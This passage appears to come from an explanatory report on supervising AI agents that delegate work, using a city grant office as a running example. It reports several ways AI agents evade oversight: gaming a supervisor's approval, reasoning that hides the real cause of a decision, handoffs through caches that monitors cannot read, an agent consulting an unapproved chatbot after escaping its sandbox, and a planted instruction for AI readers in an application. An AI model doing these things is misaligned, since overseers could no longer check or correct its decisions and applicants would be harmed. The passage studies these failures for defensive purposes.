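Without such reasons, an agent whose success depends on approval will check its work against its guess at what the supervisor accepts. Suppose the officer signs every recommendation that cites three figures from the accounts. The agent can succeed by citing any three, whether or not they bear on solvency, and will go wrong on the first file where the important fact is a missing repayment date. Lumbroso writes that such an agent "has learned the supervisor, not the task". In a chain, each agent relies on its guess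 about what the one above it accepts, so errors can compound while each approval looks normal.

Lumbroso's remedy is to record, with every consequential choice, the condition that would have changed it. For the bakery, the specialist might write, "If the brother's loan falls due this year, the bakery is not solvent." The full record would also contain the options, the recommendation, the reasons and the degree of confidence.

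An agent could make up a plausible condition, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who took no part in the work reads only the record and predicts whether a specific change to the case would change the choice. The same model then answers the original briefing again, and the changed one, without seeing its record. If the prediction is wrong, the stated reason may not have affected the choice, but the model may also answer inconsistently or have considered something that the record left out.

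The evidence for this is thin. Lumbroso describes three projects of his own in which he gave AI systems reasons and open problems instead of detailed orders. In one, a system built a navigation strip for his lecture slides in three minutes. He concedes that a skilled user might have done as well with any style of briefing, and he ran no comparison. He hasn't run the proposed test either. When he audited ten records from his own practice, he found that the field meant for the condition for reversing a choice instead described how hard the choice would be to reverse in all ten, which suggests that a required field soon fills with the wrong content.

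He also cites research on people. Across 23 experiments, giving a reason for a request improved engagement and performance by a small to moderate amount. In another study, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. This supports the claim that an explanation can win approval without informing anyone, but not the claim that agents learn to write such explanations.

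Lumbroso's example of poor oversight comes from courts in Virginia, where judges saw a recommendation based on a risk score. At the same score, they gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those they gave white defendants. The rules didn't require reasons for these particular choices, so only a later statistical study revealed the pattern. Lumbroso acknowledges that the study doesn't show that requiring reasons would have narrowed the gap, and that people can invent reasons afterwards.

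The argument about approval is plausible but not established, but acting on it takes the grant office very little effort. The good briefing already includes a request for any fact that would reverse the finding. The city can then change the repayment date of the brother's loan to next month in a copy of the file and run the specialist again. If the answer is still "solvent", the officer should find out why before giving the specialist's reasons to anyone.

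## Weighing the answer, and testing whether the agent still does

Suppose the agent leans towards approving the bakery's application, and the solvency specialist then answers "refuse". The agent has to decide how much this should change its view. The city also needs a way to test whether the agent weighs such answers or only repeats them.

### A procedure for second opinions

A simple procedure for the bakery's file has five steps:

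1. The agent records a provisional view before it reads the specialist's answer, for example, "Approve, 70% confident. Cash and the overdraft cover the debts due this year."
2. It asks for the specialist's reasons, if the answer doesn't already include them.
3. It checks what it can. The specialist has counted the brother's 15,000 euros among this year's debts, but the file gives no repayment date, so the agent asks the officer to obtain the loan agreement.
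4. It updates its view in light of the answer, the reasons and the result of the check.
5. It records what changed and why, for example, "Refuse. The loan agreement requires repayment in December."

The order matters because an agent that reads the specialist's answer before writing its own note may base its view on that answer. The officer would then see two systems agree but couldn't tell whether they had reached the conclusion separately. Ordinary software can enforce the order by holding back the specialist's answer until the agent has saved its note.

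The procedure doesn't save any work, since the agent has to assess the file itself before it can record a view. It makes sense for files with warning signs, where a second opinion is worth the extra work, but not for the headcount, which the city has handed over completely.

### Why an answer is evidence and not an instruction

The agent should read "Refuse" as a report that the specialist considers refusal correct, even though it is phrased as an order. Two large AI developers have written rules to that effect for their own models.

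Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, gives only Claude's principals the power to instruct it. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. Claude acts as the principal of any subagents it starts, but what they return is a "conversational input", like a search result or a shared document, and Claude should treat any instructions in it as information. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but base its decision on its principals' guidance.

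The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a similar rule, set out as a ranking. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from developers and then from users. Tool output, quoted text and file attachments have no authority of their own. Someone higher in the ranking can give authority to a tool's output, as a user does by asking a programming agent to add a feature to a project that has its own written conventions. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still described this "chain of command" as the core of the Spec.

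The agent has to judge how likely the specialist is to be right separately from whether it has to obey the specialist. A calculator has no authority over the agent, but the agent should almost always believe its sums. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and to be sceptical of unreliable websites.

The rule keeps the agent from changing the city's policy without the city's decision, as it would if the specialist wrote "ignore the jobs criterion for a business this small" and the agent obeyed. The rule also limits what an applicant can do with a planted sentence. The bakery's owner could write in the business plan that any AI system reading it must recommend approval, and the specialist might copy the sentence into its answer. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which a model should classify an advertising comment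 as spam even though the comment includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam.

Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and neither company claims that its models always comply. A developer who connects a specialist to the grant agent should therefore state the rule in the agent's instructions and test whether the agent follows it.

### How far one answer should move the agent

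Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the bakery deserves approval, and about 70% of the files it rates this way do deserve approval. The specialist is right 90% of the time, both for businesses that deserve approval and for those that don't, and its errors are unrelated to the agent's.

Among 1,000 such files, 700 deserve approval, and the specialist wrongly answers "refuse" for 70 of them. The other 300 deserve refusal, and it correctly answers "refuse" for 270. It therefore gives that answer 340 times, and in 70 of those cases the business deserves the grant. The agent's confidence in approval should fall to

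(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.07 / 0.34 ≈ 0.21

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The agent should now lean towards refusal, but about one in five applicants in this position deserves the money, so the agent should obtain the loan agreement before the officer signs. If the specialist had answered "approve", the agent's confidence would have risen to about 95%.

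A less reliable specialist should change the agent's confidence less. If the specialist were right only 60% of the time, the answer "refuse" would lower the agent's confidence from 70% to 61%, so the agent should still recommend approval. Under these assumptions, a contrary answer should reverse the recommendation only if the specialist's reliability exceeds the agent's confidence.

A single reliability figure can hide a tendency to err in one direction. A cautious specialist might answer "refuse" for 95% of the businesses that deserve refusal, but also for 30% of those that deserve approval. Among the same 1,000 files, it would correctly reject 285 businesses and wrongly reject 210, so a "refuse" should lower the agent's confidence in approval only to 42%. The city should measure the two error rates separately on its old applications. It should also check the agent's stated confidence against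 them, because a model that writes "70%" may be right far more or less often than that.

The specialist's reasons can change the result considerably, because the 90% is only an average. If the loan agreement shows that the brother can't ask for his money until 2029, the specialist's main reason was wrong, and the agent can return to close to its original 70%. If it requires repayment in December, the bakery can't cover this year's debts, and the agent should be much more confident in refusal than the specialist's track record alone would justify.

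### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

The calculation assumes that the agent and the specialist make errors independently. If both accept the same inflated sales forecast, the agent counts that forecast twice, and the specialist's answer adds less evidence than its track record suggests.

The effect is easiest to see with two reviewers who answer the same yes-or-no question and are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of files (0.2 × 0.2). If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the reviewers always err together, the chance that both are wrong is

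0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 12%. The table shows how often the reviewers agree and how much the officer can rely on their agreement.

| Correlation of errors | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree | Share of agreements that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

As the correlation between the reviewers' errors rises, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. At a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 84% of files, which an officer might mistake for a sign of quality. An answer they agree on is only six percentage points more reliable than a single reviewer's, compared with 14 points if their errors were independent.

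When two equally reliable reviewers disagree, each is equally likely to be right, however correlated their errors are. The agent can't use their track records to choose between them, so it has to look at their reasons.

The 0.5 is invented, but there is reason to expect some correlation between agents that use the same model. Anthropic reports that its agents often make the same choices even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of a software project the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. These examples concern choices more than errors of judgment, so they don't show how often two agents would misread the same set of accounts.

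The city can measure this by counting how many of its 200 old applications both reviewers got wrong. Independent errors would produce about eight, and a correlation of 0.5 would produce about 24. A sample of 200 is large enough to show that difference.

Anthropic attributes the similarity to the three things that define an agent: the underlying model, the software around it and its context. The city can vary all three. It could use a specialist from another developer, give that specialist bank statements the agent hasn't read, and withhold the agent's provisional view. New evidence probably helps most, because the same page can mislead two different models.

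### One liar among four scouts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well Claude models recognise an unreliable source. A "listener" agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, scripted programs that each reported on part of the situation, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

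Anthropic compared the listener with two simple policies. One averaged all the scouts' reports, and the other excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often, but Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85 while the Sonnet models dropped to 0.62. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that excluded the liar, and the models ranked in the same order in every scenario.

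The experiment resembles a grant office whose solvency model develops a fault after passing its tests. If the agent has only that model's answer, it can't discover the fault. If another delegate reports some of the same facts, such as the bakery's cash at year-end, any contradiction can alert the agent. A little duplication between delegates is therefore useful, although it uses extra tokens.

The set-up was harder than it needs to be in practice, since a developer can warn the agent that a source may be wrong. It was easier in one way, because only one delegate gave false information. If two delegates had copied the same false figure from the business plan, a majority rule would have excluded the accurate one.

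### One decisive fact among four agents

A second experiment by Anthropic tested the opposite ability, letting one agent's evidence outweigh what everyone else believes. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while further facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

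For a group to succeed, an agent has to realise that its private information matters and mention it, and the others have to accept it even though it contradicts their shared view. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option in about 85% of episodes, compared with between 17% and 36% for groups of the other models. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

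For most models, the group chose the right option after discussion less often than a coin toss would have, which is about half the time. The agents could evidently reason about the facts, since they succeeded when one of them had everything. They failed because the important facts didn't reach the others or didn't persuade them. Anthropic points out that groups of people have the same difficulty. They tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and members who know something else don't mention it or don't insist once a consensus has formed.

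In the grant office, three subagents might find that the accounts, the quotation and the business plan look fine, while a fourth has read a letter from the bank cancelling the overdraft. A vote would favour approval by three to one, even though the letter may decide the case. So the agent should collect facts from its subagents before asking for their opinions, and it shouldn't count votes. If the file is short enough, it is best to give one agent all the evidence.

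Anthropic designed and ran both experiments, and tested only its own Claude models. The results still show large differences between those models. A city that chooses a cheaper model can't assume it will handle a false report or a lone objection as well as the best one does.

### Why more scepticism helps with one problem and worsens the other

To guard against the lying scout, a developer might instruct the agent to distrust any source that contradicts the others. This would help the listener, but in the overdraft example it would lead the agent to dismiss the one subagent that had read the bank's letter. An instruction to take every objection seriously would help the agent avoid that mistake, but it would also help the lying scout.

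Anthropic concludes that no single level of trust can solve both problems. People adjust their trust to the circumstances, often with the help of institutions that agents mostly lack. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with an interest in the outcome but also protect a lone witness. Anthropic notes that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they didn't act on this without prompting.

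The lying scout contradicts the others about facts they have also observed, while the subagent with the bank's letter contradicts their conclusion with a fact they haven't seen. Before the agent discounts a dissenting answer, it should check whether the others had access to the same evidence. If they did, their agreement counts against the dissenter to the extent that their errors are independent. If they didn't, the agent should examine the dissenter's evidence, as it would by reading the bank's letter.

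### How easily models give in to other models

Several studies have measured how often a language model drops a correct answer because other models disagree with it. Researchers call this conformity, after the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often abandoned a correct judgment when a unanimous group contradicted them.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered a question alone. It then answered again after reading that several other models agreed on a different answer. When four of them unanimously gave the same wrong answer, the models gave up

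- 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge,
- 54.8% on difficult science questions, and
- 71.0% on short factual questions without answer options.

A single wrong answer from another participant was enough to make the models abandon 11.2% of their correct answers on the broad test. Between 84% and 89% of the abandoned answers changed to exactly the one the other participants had given, so the models weren't simply confused by the extra text.

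On the broad test, the most resistant model abandoned 1.8% of its correct answers when a unanimous group disagreed, and the least resistant abandoned 83.7%. Accuracy predicted the difference to some extent and size didn't, but the subject mattered more. The models gave in most often in subjects where they had little knowledge to check the group's answer against. This is a problem for delegation, because an agent usually asks for help on questions it can't easily check.

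The way the others phrased their answer had a smaller effect. The group reversed 24.9% of correct answers on the broad test when it attached one line of reasoning, and 18.6% when it expressed great certainty. The models seem to treat a stated reason as evidence, even when it supports a wrong answer. Asking the specialist for reasons is therefore useful only if the agent checks them.

The identity of the other models also affects whether a model adopts their answer. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models wrong answers from seven unanimous peers. Without labels, the models adopted the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. The figure rose to 16.7% when the peers were labeled as members of the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they were labeled as members of another. Even a meaningless label had this effect. A model assigned to "Group Blue"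 followed a unanimous "Group Green" in only 4.2% of trials. The exception was human majorities, which the models resisted no more than they resisted unlabeled peers.

The lower figure for outsiders doesn't reflect better judgment, because the models hadn't checked anything. They would presumably discount a correct answer from another group in the same way, though these trials used only wrong ones. In the grant office, software could remove the specialist's name from its answer and attach the specialist's measured error rates for the type of business in question. The agent could then trust or doubt the answer based on the specialist's past accuracy.

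Studies disagree about whether one dissenter protects a model from a wrong majority. Hussain and Nielbo found that a single correct dissenter lowered conformity on the broad test from 22.8% to 15.3%, but *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) suggests that a lone dissenter can increase conformity, as larger majorities do. Soffer and colleagues found that the effect depended on group labels. A correct ally from the majority's own group changed almost nothing. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally didn't, conformity rose from 16.7% without an ally to 21.4% with one. A developer therefore can't rely on a second subagent to correct the agent merely by disagreeing with the first.

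These studies used scripted answers and mostly small or medium-sized models, so the rates don't apply to a frontier model in a real office. But they show that the danger is common and that its size depends heavily on the model, the question and the presentation.

### What a better prompt can and can't do

Hussain and Nielbo also tried to make models less conformist. They measured Resistance, the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the others are wrong, and Receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the others are right. Earlier studies of these methods had measured only whether models resisted wrong answers, so a model that never changed its answer would have looked ideal.

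Hussain and Nielbo tested six methods. Five asked for an immediate answer, and none of those five improved both Resistance and Receptivity. Reflection, the strongest of the earlier methods, raised Resistance on the broad test by 7.9 percentage points but lowered Receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo wrote one prompt specifically to avoid this trade-off, instructing the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. With that prompt, Resistance rose by 4.9 points, but Receptivity still fell by 10.7.

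They say this happens because the model has only two things to go on, its own answer and the claim that others disagree. A prompt can make the model favour one or the other, but it can't show which is correct, because a confident group looks the same whether the group is right or wrong.

The remaining method was to have the model work through the question step by step before answering. This raised Resistance by 7.2 points and Receptivity by 9.6 in mathematics and the physical sciences, but changed neither by much in subjects that depend on memory. On the difficult science questions, which these models usually got wrong, reasoning produced the same trade-off as the other methods. It seems to help only when the model can work out the answer reliably, since a wrong derivation gives no useful evidence. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after they had seen the overall pattern, so the result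 needs to be tested in another study.

Soffer and colleagues likewise found that step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels. However, they tested only wrong majorities in these trials, so the result doesn't show how often reasoning models would accept a correction.

The third step of the procedure is therefore the most valuable for the grant agent. Obtaining the loan agreement adds evidence from neither the agent nor the specialist. Hussain and Nielbo expect searches and tool calls to improve both measures for this reason, even on questions a model can't work out for itself, but they haven't tested this.

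### A test of retained judgment

The same two measures can show whether an agent still exercises judgment of its own. The city could run the test as follows:

1. The agent assesses old applications with known correct outcomes, without help from the specialist.
2. The developer picks 50 files that the agent got right and 50 that it got wrong.
3. The agent assesses these files again, this time with an answer that appears to come from the specialist. The developer has planted a wrong answer in the first 50 files and a right one in the other 50.
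4. The developer counts how often the agent keeps its correct answers and how often it corrects its wrong ones.

The planted answers should match the specialist's real ones in format, length and tone, and include reasons. Otherwise the agent might recognise a wrong answer by its style. The test also needs enough files that the agent gets wrong. If the agent is right on 80% of files, 200 old applications will yield only about 40 errors, so the city would need around 250 applications to get about 50.

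Suppose the agent holds firm in 30 of the 50 files with wrong advice and switches in 45 of the 50 with right advice. Its scores are 0.60 and 0.90. The table compares it with other agents.

| Agent | Keeps its answer when the advice is wrong | Switches when the advice is right | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays every answer | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ignores every answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin to decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
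| The agent in the example | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Always recognises good advice | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column shows how well the agent distinguishes good advice from bad. An agent that switches at random in a fixed share of cases gets zero there, whatever that share is. A developer who looked only at the second score would rank the pure relay above the agent in the example.

By this measure, the models Hussain and Nielbo tested showed some judgment. Without any special prompt, they averaged 74.9% Resistance and 59.6% Receptivity on the broad test, which gives about 0.35. On the short factual questions, they averaged 17.8% and 94.3%, which gives about 0.12 and makes them close to pure relays.

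### When weighing the answer beats relaying it

The scores also help to decide whether the agent should weigh the specialist's answers at all. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time alone, the specialist is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When both are right, on 72% of files, the agent keeps the correct answer. On 8% of files only the agent is right, and it holds firm in 60% of them. On 18% only the specialist is right, and the agent switches in 90% of them. Its overall accuracy is

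0.72 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.18 × 0.90 = 0.93

This is better than the 80% the agent achieves alone and the 90% it would achieve by relaying the specialist's answer. With these scores, weighing the answer beats relaying it only while the specialist is right less than 96% of the time. Above that, the city should consider a full handoff. A specialist that is right less than 64% of the time would make the agent less accurate than it is alone.

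If the two systems make many of the same errors, they can correct each other on fewer files, so the possible gain is smaller. The city can avoid the assumption by going through its old files and counting how often each system is right when the other is wrong.

### Where the measure comes from, and what it misses

Hussain and Nielbo trace their two measures to research on people. Asch's experiments show how often people give in, but not whether those who resist have good judgment. In 1965, the psychologist Richard Willis distinguished independence, in which a person judges each claim on its merits, from anticonformity, in which a person refuses to change their mind. The difference shows only when the group is right. Dan Sperber and colleagues added in 2010 that people who depend on communication can't protect themselves by becoming harder to persuade in general, because they would also stop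 learning from others.

Research on people who rely on AI systems faces the same difficulty. Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, as in the study that Lumbroso cites. Testing only correct recommendations would have made the explanations seem to improve people's decisions, and testing only incorrect ones would have made them seem harmful.

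One weakness of the test is its small sample. With 50 files in each group, a score of 0.60 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.46 and 0.72, and a score of 0.90 with a true rate between about 0.79 and 0.96. This is precise enough to distinguish the agent in the example from a pure relay, but not to detect a small decline from one month to the next.

Some answers may also change for reasons unrelated to the advice. A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, and some of its correct answers were lucky guesses that would change easily. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only the answers that a model had also kept against one wrong peer, a unanimous group reversed 14.7% of them on the broad test, instead of 22.8%. The city can estimate the effect by running the 100 files again without advice and counting how many answers change.

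The scores also depend on how hard the errors in the planted advice are to spot. Almost any agent will reject the claim that a bakery with three employees has sixty, but very few will detect a wrong figure that also appears in the accounts. The best source of wrong answers is therefore the specialist's own past mistakes. If there are too few of those, a person who knows the work should write realistic ones.

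The test also cannot cover questions without a correct answer, such as how much weight one weak year deserves. A good score shows only that the agent's answers respond to the quality of the advice, not that its recorded reasons are the real ones.

The city should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model, its instructions or the specialist. Wang and Vemuri found that the larger models they tested agreed with a tool more often, so a more capable model may not be more independent. If the first score falls close to zero, the agent is just relaying the specialist's answers. The city should either redesign the arrangement or treat it as a full handoff and check whether it meets the conditions for one.

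## What a monitor can no longer see

The test with planted advice measures how well the agent distinguishes good answers from bad ones across a hundred files, but it doesn't show why the city refused one bakery. Finding that out requires reading the reasoning behind the refusal, and once the agent has delegated work, that reasoning may be somewhere the city's monitor doesn't cover.

### How chain-of-thought monitoring works

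In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or another language model reads the reasoning that an agent writes before it acts, usually together with a record of its actions. In the grant office, it could work like this:

1. The agent reasons about the bakery in writing, calls its tools and drafts a recommendation. Software saves all of this as a trace.
2. The monitor reads the trace with a specific question, such as whether the applicant's neighbourhood influenced the recommendation.
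3. If the monitor answers yes or is unsure, the software holds the recommendation back and sends the trace to the officer.

OpenAI uses a similar system for its own programming agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reads the agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can't prevent the actions it flags, which matters a lot if the agent has already emailed the owner's brother, but little if it has only drafted a recommendation.

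The method is attractive because an agent's reasoning may reveal what its output leaves out. An agent might mention only weak sales in its recommendation, after reasoning that customers avoid the area. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called the method a unique opportunity for AI safety, but warned that it is imperfect and may be fragile. The *Technical primer* (2026) from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

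Chain-of-thought monitoring works only if the reasons that determined the action appear in the text, the monitor receives that text, and the monitor can understand it.

The first assumption can fail even when an agent works alone. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

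Those models are old, but newer ones may be harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability. Better pretraining improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in their chain of thought. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

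Delegation threatens the second assumption, because the monitor may never receive the text in which the delegate reasoned.

### Where the reasoning goes

Suppose the agent starts a subagent to forecast the bakery's sales. The subagent writes in its own context that customers avoid the street after dark, but returns only "Sales will be 15% below plan." The agent concludes that the bakery can't afford the promised job and recommends refusal. A monitor that reads the agent's trace sees only the forecast and a sensible conclusion. The agent hasn't hidden anything, since it never saw the forbidden reason.

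*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, argues that agents in such systems deliberate across several contexts and handoffs, so no single log contains all the reasoning. The report does not measure this, but the claim follows directly from context isolation.

A monitor that receives every trace can still miss the problem if it reads each one separately. In the delegation chain described earlier, one model prompts another to "assess trading conditions at this address". The last model's trace contains an assessment of a street, which would be harmless in most settings, and no reference to a grant. The grant appears in the first agent's trace, without the street. The monitor would have to read both traces together to see that the neighbourhood influenced the decision.

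The city can at least save the traces of subagents it runs itself. If the delegate is an outside provider's model, the provider decides what the city gets. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish four levels of access:

- the model's internal computation
- the raw reasoning it writes
- a processed version, such as a summary by the provider
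- the explanation in the user's interface

Each step down the list can lose or distort information. A summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Summaries are common. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, could get only summarised reasoning from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. If the solvency specialist wrote "weak location, though I may be overrating this" and the provider shortened it to "assessed local demand", the monitor would read a true statement that omits both the weak location and the specialist's uncertainty.

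An agent may also use a provider that nobody has approved. Doan reports in *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* that an OpenAI agent in training consulted an outside chatbot without permission in September 2026. If the grant agent did this, the city would have neither the chatbot's reasoning nor a contract entitling it to ask for it.

### Handoffs without text

Agents can also exchange information without writing anything. As a language model reads text, each layer computes numbers called keys and values for every token. The model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that when two agents use the same model architecture, the sender's cache fits the receiver's layers. The sender can therefore pass on its cache instead of a written message, and the receiver continues from the sender's internal state.

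Developers have good reasons to try this, because a cache preserves much more of what the sender computed than a written message does. *KVMARK* cites consistent gains in accuracy over text on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming, with no additional training. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) mentions a design for medical diagnosis in which hospitals' agents keep patient records on site and send one another only compact blocks of cache.

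A monitor can't read a cache as it reads a message. *LCGuard* (2026) points out that safety mechanisms in multi-agent systems typically examine outputs or tool actions, so they don't limit what agents pass to each other in caches. In the grant office, a subagent might read a rent payment that includes the street name and then pass its cache to the main agent. A filter that blocks messages containing the address wouldn't detect it there. The monitor could still read anything the two agents wrote down.

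The safeguards that researchers have proposed solve other problems. The watermark in *KVMARK* is meant to reveal whether someone has tampered with a cache, and *LCGuard* alters caches to make private information harder to recover. Neither produces a message an officer could read. A city that uses a commercial model over the internet normally exchanges text with it, but can't tell how models inside the provider's system communicate with each other.

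### How much information the monitor loses

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses mutual information to describe what a monitor can learn from a chain of thought. Mutual information, written I(A;B|C), measures how much A reduces uncertainty about B for someone who already knows C. It is zero if A doesn't help.

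Let X be the prompt, Z the model's written reasoning, O its output and Y the property that the monitor is looking for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Let δ be the gain in accuracy that an ideal monitor gets from reading Z as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y;Z|X))

so the reasoning can help only if it contains information about Y that the prompt doesn't. If Y depends only on the prompt and the output, then

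I(Z;O|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if I(Z;O|X) is zero, I(Y;Z|X) is also zero, and a monitor that already has X learns nothing more about Y by reading Z. Reading the reasoning can therefore help a monitor only if the reasoning is informative about the output.

This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because all the shared information may be in the second term. Suppose the agent's reasoning reveals only whether it will recommend approval or refusal, but the monitor's task is to detect misquoted figures in the recommendation. If misquotations are equally common in approvals and refusals, the reasoning helps predict the output but doesn't help the monitor detect them.

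Real monitors do worse than the ideal one for two reasons. The "information gap" is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do, for instance because the model reasons in a private code. The "elicitation error" is its failure to recognise the property even when it knows the output. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to cause most of the shortfall with current models, which are not very good at reasoning in a private code.

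Their analysis covers a single model, so the following extension to delegation goes beyond their paper. Let W be the reasoning that a delegate writes in its own context. By the chain rule for mutual information, the agent's and the delegate's reasoning together provide

I(Y;Z,W|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(W;Y|Z,X)

A monitor that reads Z but not W loses the last term. The loss is zero if the delegate's answer gives the agent everything in W that bears on Y and the agent writes it down in Z. The loss is usually large if the delegate returns only a verdict.

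Suppose an outside model decides each application and the agent relays the verdict. In half of the applications, the model uses the applicant's neighbourhood, which it is forbidden to do. It refuses 80% of applicants when it uses the neighbourhood and 40% when it doesn't. Y is whether it used the neighbourhood, and the agent's reasoning contains only the verdict. Among 1,000 applications, the model refuses 400 of the 500 where it used the neighbourhood and 200 of the 500 where it didn't.

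| | Refused | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model used the neighbourhood | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| It didn't | 200 | 300 | 500 |

A monitor that sees only verdicts does best by assuming that the model used the neighbourhood in every refusal and in no approval. It is then right in 400 + 300 = 700 files, or 70%, compared with 50% without the verdicts and 100% with an honest W. Determining whether the model used the neighbourhood takes one bit of information per file. The verdict supplies about 0.12 bits, and the monitor loses the other 0.88 when it loses W.

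The monitor also gives the same answer for all 600 refused applicants, so the 70% figure doesn't help the officer identify which of them have grounds for an appeal.

Anwar and colleagues, however, assume that Y depends on the prompt and the output. They are unsure whether their account fits properties of the process that produced the output, such as whether the model used the neighbourhood. The chain rule and the limit on δ still hold for such properties, because they apply to any Y, but I(Z;O|X) no longer has to be above zero. For example, a model might refuse a hopeless applicant whatever it thinks of the neighbourhood, and its reasoning could then reveal a forbidden consideration that never affected the decision.

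A high I(Z;O|X) is also of little use for judging an agent that delegates. If an agent writes "the specialist says refuse" and then recommends refusal, its reasoning predicts its output perfectly. This matters because Anwar and colleagues propose this quantity as a training reward. They trained small models on three tasks that could be solved by cheating, while also rewarding them for getting past a monitor. Adding the proposed reward made the reasoning cover the route to the answer more completely, and on a programming task the coverage score rose from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4. The method may well keep a single model's reasoning informative, but it would give a relay no reason to obtain or disclose W.

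### What the monitorability studies tested

The calculation assumes that W is honest. The main studies of monitorability help in judging that assumption, because they test how much a monitor learns about a model's behaviour from that model's own reasoning. They didn't test delegation, so they don't show how well monitoring works across a handoff.

The broadest set of tests comes from Guan and colleagues, who published it in 2025 and whose work several later papers describe. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), it has three parts:

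- **Intervention:** the researchers change the input, and the monitor looks for evidence that the change influenced the model.
- **Process:** the monitor looks for a valid route to the answer in the reasoning.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor looks for signs of a particular behaviour, such as cheating on an impossible programming task.

Guan and colleagues compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. Duzan and Stickland put the overall result of that study at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that caught 85% and cleared 90% would score 0.77. Guan and colleagues also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, as cited in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). An agent that hands the hard part of a question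 to another system may write less itself, which could make its own trace less informative.

These scores suggest that W would often be worth reading. But an applicant's neighbourhood is an especially difficult case, because it can influence a judgment without anyone telling the model to use or hide it.

#### When the model needs its written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring fails mainly when a model doesn't need its chain of thought. A model that can answer without it may write a justification for an answer it has already reached. They also argued that a monitor should be able to rely on the written steps if the model needs them.

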